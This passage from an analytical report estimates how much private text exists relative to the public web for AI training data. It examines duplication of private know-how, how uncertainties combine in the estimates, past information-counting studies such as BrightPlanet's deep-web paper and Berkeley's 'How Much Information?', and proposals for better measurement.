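Private code could change the result more than any of this. Educating Silicon estimates that it amounts to 20 trillion tokens, which would be 0.4% to 2% of the private total. If most of that code counts as know-how, the share is well above 0.1% even without documents such as repair reports.

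### Why the number of tokens is a poor guide

Private know-how could equal the published record in size and still add little to it, because much of it repeats what is already public. The fault report about the nylon housings, for example, adds only that this factory's dryer has a filter that clogs. Plastics suppliers already tell customers to dry nylon before moulding it, and textbooks explain that damp pellets cause streaks.

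NVIDIA's results give a rough idea of the overlap. Without any internal text, GPT-4 correctly answered 58% of the multiple-choice questions about NVIDIA's own designs. Some of those answers will have been lucky guesses, but others probably followed from general knowledge of chip design. A better test would use open-ended questions from many companies' documents and count how many a current model could answer without seeing the documents.

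Companies also repeat each other. If a thousand factories have each written their own instructions for drying nylon, there are a thousand versions of the same advice in different words, which ordinary deduplication wouldn't catch. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) describes a small language model for manufacturing that did consistently better when its developers removed documents with similar meanings from the training data. If each piece of private know-how exists in twenty versions, 10 trillion tokens contain only half a trillion tokens of distinct know-how.

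On the other hand, a few documents can be more useful than millions of others. *FactoryLLM* (2026) mentions a maintenance chatbot at the German engineering company Bosch that drew on 49 documents from five production stations. NVIDIA's engineers tested their chatbot with a library of about 1,800 documents. The number and length of its passages imply that the library had under 9 million tokens, less than a two-thousandth of the full collection. GPT-4's average rating rose by 1.7 points on a seven-point scale when it could look things up in the library. NVIDIA's own model gained less from the library but still got better ratings than GPT-4, so it probably learned something useful from the rest of the collection too.

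A lot of know-how isn't in any of these counts because nobody wrote it down. An experienced operator may hear that a bearing is about to fail without being able to describe the sound. Written records can also be too thin to use. *Building Domain-Specific Small Language Models via Guided Data Generation* (2025) gives inconsistent documentation as one reason it is hard to build models for industrial repair work. Google's timelines suggest that companies can recover some unwritten know-how by recording what people do, but it is much easier to record someone typing code than someone adjusting a machine by hand.

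### Can others rebuild what companies keep private?

Some people think the missing knowledge is small in volume but will determine how much work AI can take over. *A Stargate for Data*, a blog post by willdepue, calls it the "dark matter of the internet" and argues that AI can only automate the economy as fast as developers can collect data about it. To do a whole job, a model has to handle rare cases as well as common ones, and companies seldom publish how they handle the rare ones. A dataset that improves a model by 1% could therefore be worth a huge price if it lets the model do all of a job instead of 99% of it. The post estimates that AI developers already pay outside suppliers about $7 billion a year for data, and predicts that this will exceed $100 billion a year by 2030.

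The opposing view is that engineers or AI systems can rediscover most of this know-how from public science and their own experiments. A reader replying to the post suggests that simulations could produce new data about physical and biological systems, but warns that this fails for systems we don't understand well enough to simulate, such as the inside of a cell. *WaferSAGE* (2026) offers some support from chip manufacturing. Its developers had little data on defects in silicon wafers, so they generated artificial training examples. Small models trained on these did better than large general-purpose ones, but the developers still needed experts to judge the results.

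NVIDIA's scripting test suggests that the private facts hardest to rebuild are often the least useful to anyone else. Nobody could work out the function names in NVIDIA's design tool from physics or experiment, but only people who use the tool need to know them. The right temperature for drying nylon is useful to every factory that moulds it, and any of those factories could find it in an afternoon of trials.

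Know-how is therefore most valuable to outsiders when it applies widely but is slow or expensive to rediscover. A programmer can test a fix in minutes, but the power systems in Wasiak's project were expected to stay in service for over 30 years, and no experiment can quickly show which parts will wear out in year 25. For equipment like that, a company's old fault reports might be impossible to replace, even if they total only a few million tokens.

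The evidence so far favours rebuilding, at least for software and circuit design. Training on NVIDIA's private text improved its model's knowledge of the company's own designs far more than its knowledge of circuit design in general, where GPT-4 did better without that text. But programmers and chip designers publish an unusual amount, so public text already covers much of what they know. The same experiment might give very different results in a trade that publishes little, such as repairing ships' engines.

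## How far can these estimates be trusted?

The range for technical know-how, like most other conclusions about private data, depends on the total amount of private text. The ratio of private to public text ranges from about 1 to about 30, depending on how each is defined.

### One set of data, many ratios

All amounts in this table are in trillions of tokens.

| Private text | Public text | Ratio |
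|---|---|---|
| Messages, one year of email and closed platforms, as published by Villalobos and colleagues: 2,385 | Indexed web: 510 | 5 |
| The same, with five years of email and the message conversion corrected: 5,460 | Indexed web: 510 | 11 |
| Educating Silicon's messages and email: 1,850 | High-quality web text: 60 to 160 | 12 to 31 |
| Educating Silicon's messages and email: 1,850 | Indexed web: 510 | 4 |
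| Messages and email written in one year: 880 | Text uploaded to the internet in 2024: 180 to 500 | 2 to 5 |
| Enterprise text, middle estimate: 1,500 | Indexed web: 510 | 3 |
| Company documents and work chat only: 450 | Indexed web: 510 | 0.9 |

Educating Silicon's estimate of private text is 4 times the amount of raw web text, or up to 31 times the amount of filtered web text. The higher ratio is less fair because it compares unfiltered private text with web text filtered for quality. If a quarter of the messages and email were good enough to train on, the ratio to high-quality web text would fall to between 3 and 8.

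The ratio of 11 also depends on counting all text on closed platforms as private, though anyone with an account can read many of the posts. Counting that text as public gives 4,700 trillion tokens of private text and 1,270 trillion of public text, a ratio of under 4.

Definitions affect other measurements of information just as much. Hilbert and López (2012), in *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity*, estimated in three ways how much data the internet carried in 2007. If every connection had run at its advertised speed all day, the total would have been 13.6 zettabytes. Counting only the hours that people said they spent online reduced it to 0.9 zettabytes. Traffic on the main networks came to 0.068 zettabytes, one two-hundredth of the first figure.

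### How the errors combine

Each of these totals comes from multiplying several uncertain inputs, so it makes sense to describe errors as factors. An input with an error factor of 3 could be three times too high or three times too low. The product of two such inputs could be off by a factor of 9, but only if both are too high or both are too low. Independent errors often partly cancel.

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, which gives a simple rule for independent errors. If the inputs have error factors f₁, f₂ and so on, the combined factor F is given by

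ln F = √((ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + …)

Two independent errors of a factor of 3 combine to a factor of about 4.7, but an error of a factor of 3 and one of 1.5 combine to only 3.2. The largest error therefore matters most, and small ones add little.

The next table starts from the ratio of 11 and changes one input at a time. The ranges for the numbers of years are partly guesses. The other ranges come from the disagreements between sources described in earlier sections.

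| Input | Range tried | Resulting ratio | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages in Google's index | 1,200 billion to 100 billion | 2 to 27 | 12 |
| Years of text kept | 1 year of email and 2¼ of messages, to 10 and 6 | 4 to 17 | 4.3 |
| Tokens per web page | 1,750 to 645 | 11 to 29 | 2.7 |
| Words per email | 50 to 170 | 11 to 25 | 2.3 |
| Unique emails per day | 11 billion to 31 billion | 7 to 12 | 1.6 |
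| Text on closed platforms | 140 trillion to 3,000 trillion tokens | 9 to 15 | 1.6 |
| Instant messages sent per day | 50 billion to 100 billion | 9 to 11 | 1.2 |

The high figure for words per email assumes that 57% of the average Enron email is new text. The low figure for tokens per page leaves out menus and other boilerplate.

The size of Google's index has by far the largest effect, although it has nothing to do with private text. Retention comes second. The share of unique emails matters less than one might expect, partly because email is only a little over half of the private total. The length of an instant message hardly matters: the two estimates use 5.66 and 5.85 words, and switching between them changes the ratio by about 1%. (Both apply an average from WhatsApp to every other app, so the true error is probably larger.)

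The square root of each number in the last column is roughly that input's error factor. Combining all seven with the formula gives a factor of about 5 in each direction, so the ratio could be from about 2 to 50. If every error shifted the ratio in the same direction, the factor would be over 30. Measured by the squared terms in the formula, the index accounts for about 60% of the combined uncertainty and retention for another 20%.

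This range of 2 to 50 is about as wide as the range of 1 to 30 that comes from changing the definitions. Settling how much larger private text is would therefore require both better data and agreement on what to count.

The calculation is only approximate, because the ranges are judgements and some of the inputs are added rather than multiplied. It also can't account for text that both estimates leave out, such as messages on Telegram. But an error in the number of tokens per word largely cancels out of the ratio, because it affects the token counts for both private and public text.

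### Estimates that share their inputs

The formula only works if the errors are independent, and agreement between two estimates is only reassuring if they don't rely on the same numbers. The two main estimates of private text share several inputs.

Villalobos and colleagues take their daily email count from the Radicati Group, and Educating Silicon's count probably comes from the same firm. If so, and the firm's count is double the true number, both email estimates are double what they should be, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

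Both estimates also start from Meta's own message counts, though from different years, and both assume 50 words per email. Villalobos and colleagues support that figure with a research collection of email conversations, while the blogger cites the Enron emails and a personal inbox. The inbox is independent evidence, but it belongs to only one person.

The two estimates are more independent of each other in how they remove copies and how many years of text they count, but these are also the steps where they differ most. So their similar totals for private text are weak evidence that either is right.

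### How older counts held up

People have published estimates of the world's total information for decades, and some of the older ones compared the web with text that search engines couldn't reach. The accuracy of the earlier estimates gives some idea of how wrong the current ones might be.

**The deep web.** In 2000, Michael Bergman of BrightPlanet, a company that sold software for searching the deep web, estimated that the deep web was 400 to 550 times the size of the ordinary web. According to BrightPlanet's white paper *The Deep Web*, updated in 2001, he first estimated the number of deep-web sites from the overlap between lists of them. One list had 5,081 sites, another had 2,969, and 156 were on both. The first list therefore contained about 5% of the second, and if it contained the same share of all deep-web sites, there were about 97,000.

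Bergman estimated the size of 100 sites, found an average of 5.43 million records, and multiplied by 100,000 sites to get 543 billion documents. The ordinary web had about 1 billion. The 100,000 sites held an estimated 7,500 terabytes of data, compared with 19 terabytes on the ordinary web.

The updated paper doubled the number of sites to 200,000 but kept the old totals, so its printed multiplication no longer produces them. It also gives the average site size as 74.4 megabytes, but the total requires 74.4 gigabytes, which is also the combined size of 5.43 million records of 13.7 kilobytes each.

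The sampling is a more serious problem. The median site had 4,950 records, about a thousandth of the average, so a few huge sites among the 100 determined nearly the whole result. BrightPlanet also had to inspect 700 sites to find 100 whose size it could estimate. Much of the data was not text. Two US government archives of climate and satellite data held 78% of the total for the sixty largest sites. Villalobos and colleagues, who count only text on closed platforms, estimate that the deep web is about 1.5 times the size of the indexed web.

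**Email and the web in 2000.** Lyman and Varian (2000) led a group at the University of California, Berkeley, that tried to count all the information produced in a year. *Internet*, a chapter of their study *How Much Information?*, estimated that people would send 610 billion to 1,100 billion emails in 2000. At 18.5 kilobytes each, those emails would total 11,285 to 20,350 terabytes, or 200 to 800 times the 25 to 50 terabytes on the ordinary web.

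The chapter also estimated how much of this email people kept. The email provider Mail.com used 27 terabytes for 14.5 million mailboxes, or under 2 megabytes each. At that size, the world's 500 million mailboxes would hold about 900 terabytes, or roughly three weeks of new email. Counting only stored email lowered the ratio to between 18 and 36.

Counting only text lowers the ratio of email to web data much further. At 18.5 kilobytes each, 900 terabytes is about 49 billion emails. If each had 50 words, or 275 bytes of text, they held 13 terabytes of text in total. UC Berkeley estimated that the web held 10 to 20 terabytes of text, so the ratio would be about 1, although the same data had made email look hundreds of times larger than the web.

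People keep far more email now that storage is cheap, so UC Berkeley's estimate of three weeks is no guide to how long they keep it today. But the current ratio of 11 is based on an assumption of five years, which has less evidence behind it than UC Berkeley's estimate had.

The 2003 edition of *How Much Information?*, produced by SIMS, a school at Berkeley, estimated a year's original email at 440,606 terabytes and the ordinary web at 167 terabytes. The ratio of email to web had risen to about 2,600 to 1. This time the group multiplied IDC's figure of 31 billion emails a day by an average size of 59 kilobytes and removed about a third as spam. A 59-kilobyte email of plain text would have over 10,000 words, so most of those bytes must have been attachments and formatting.

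The report also lists a figure of 14.9 billion emails a day, which would halve the total. It gives the yearly total before removing spam as 667,585 terabytes in one place and as 3.35 petabytes, about 200 times smaller, in another.

The 2003 edition corrected some of the first edition's estimates. It raised the estimate of all new information in 1999 from between 1 and 2 exabytes to between 2 and 3, and put email in 2000 at 10 billion messages a day, three to six times the earlier figure for that year. But it estimated the deep web by multiplying its new figure for the ordinary web by BrightPlanet's old ratio, rather than measuring the deep web again. The result was as high as 91,850 terabytes, so the deep web appeared to have grown twelvefold in three years.

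Even the figure for the ordinary web was less precise than it looked. SIMS downloaded 9,806 sites, which took up 33.1 gigabytes, and scaled this up to 42.8 million web servers to get 167 terabytes. It gave a margin of error of plus or minus 1, presumably in terabytes, but multiplying without rounding gives about 144 terabytes.

Hilbert and López published an estimate of the world's storage capacity in 2011. They used more than 1,100 sources to cover 60 technologies, from paper to hard disks, and multiplied the number of devices by the capacity of each. A year later they revised their total for 2007 from 295 to 309 exabytes, a change of only 5%.

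The 2012 article's figures for communication are less consistent. It gives a total of 1.15 zettabytes for 2007 but later gives 1.9 zettabytes for broadcasting alone.

Such a small revision makes the storage estimate look more reliable than the email counts, probably because there are good records of how many devices companies sell. But the storage estimate includes empty disk space. Hilbert and López also excluded traffic on companies' internal networks from their communication figures, because no statistics existed. BrightPlanet had excluded companies' internal documents for a similar reason.

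The largest of the older totals comes from a project at the University of California, San Diego. In *How Much Information?* (2011), Short, Bohn and Baru estimated that the world's company servers processed and delivered 9.57 zettabytes in 2008, about 3 terabytes per worker. They divided what companies spent on servers by the cost per unit of performance in standard tests, then converted the performance into bytes.

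The estimate by Short and colleagues assumes that companies buy servers efficiently and that the tests resemble real work. Their total was 8 times IDC's 1.2 zettabytes for 2010 and about 530 times the 18 exabytes in the 2003 Berkeley report, but each study measured something different. Bohn called most of the server data "incredibly transient" in *Business information consumption* (2011), because servers create, use and discard it within seconds without anyone seeing it.

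The San Diego project also counted the bytes and words that Americans read, watched and heard on an average day in 2008. Computer games made up more than half of the 34 gigabytes but only 2.5% of the roughly 100,000 words. Print made up about 9% of the words and 0.03% of the bytes.

### What each estimate can support

The best current estimates are probably right to within a factor of ten. Others support only loose claims, such as "more than" or "not negligible". A few give no useful information about the amount of text.

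| Estimate | What it supports | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Indexed web, 510 trillion tokens | Order of magnitude | The published interval is a factor of 4 each way, and most known errors fit within it |
| Stored instant messages, 650 to 1,600 trillion | Order of magnitude | Meta publishes message counts, but nobody has measured retention |
| Stored email, 1,200 to 3,100 trillion | Order of magnitude, barely | Both estimates rely on a daily count with no published method |
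| Closed platforms, 760 trillion | Direction only | The method assumes that text is proportional to visits |
| Company documents and work chat, 450 trillion | Direction only | The low and high cases differ by a factor of 85 |
| Private code, 20 trillion | Direction only | It starts from a guess about all code ever written |
| Know-how as 0.1% to 1% of private text | Direction only | It relies heavily on 800 labelled emails from one project |
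| IDC's zettabytes, used as a measure of text | Nothing | They cover every format and have no published text share |
| "A million times more data" | Nothing | It compares all data with a text training set |
| "99%" of enterprise data and the 80% rule | Nothing | They have no traceable measurement behind them |

The overall ratio of stored private text to the indexed web, about 11, is reliable as an order-of-magnitude estimate. Even the low end of the error range is about 2, which supports the claim that there is more stored private text than indexed web text, but only if private text includes personal email and messages. For company documents and work chat alone, the ratio is too close to 1 to say which is larger.

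### How to get better numbers

The easiest way to improve these estimates would be for Google to publish how many pages its index holds and how much text they contain. An exact page count alone would cut the error factor for the ratio from about 5 to under 3. Google presumably already knows the page count, and publishing it would reveal nothing about any user.

Email and chat providers could do the same for private text. UC Berkeley's estimate from Mail.com shows how much even one provider's total can help, though a modern version should count text rather than disk space. Google could report the number of words in all Gmail messages, excluding attachments and quoted replies, by year and by whether a person or a machine sent them. This would cover a third of the world's stored email, according to Educating Silicon's figures. Good figures for both retention and the index would reduce the error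 factor to about 2.

Researchers could also measure retention without the providers' help. Volunteers could run a small program on their own computers that counts the words in their sent mail for each year and reports only the totals. Counting sent mail avoids most duplicates and newsletters. The volunteers wouldn't be typical of all email users, but a thousand mailboxes would still be much better evidence than a guess that people keep their email for five years.

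Enterprise text needs an audit because it is spread over so many systems. An auditor could run a counting program inside a sample of companies and take out only the token counts for email, chat, documents and code, before and after removing copies. The program could also compare coded fingerprints of documents to check how much text is duplicated between companies, without revealing the contents.

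A sample of 100 companies might be enough to narrow the estimate of tokens per worker, for which the current low and high guesses differ by a factor of 13. If tokens per worker follow a log-normal distribution, with about two-thirds of companies within a factor of 3 of the median, the average from 100 companies would be accurate to about 30% either way.

As BrightPlanet's experience shows, a random sample might miss the few largest employers, or include one and give it too much weight, so the auditor should count those separately. Companies that take part may also keep tidier records than those that refuse. To test for this, the auditor could request one figure, such as the size of the email archive, from every company that refuses, and compare the answers with those from participating companies.
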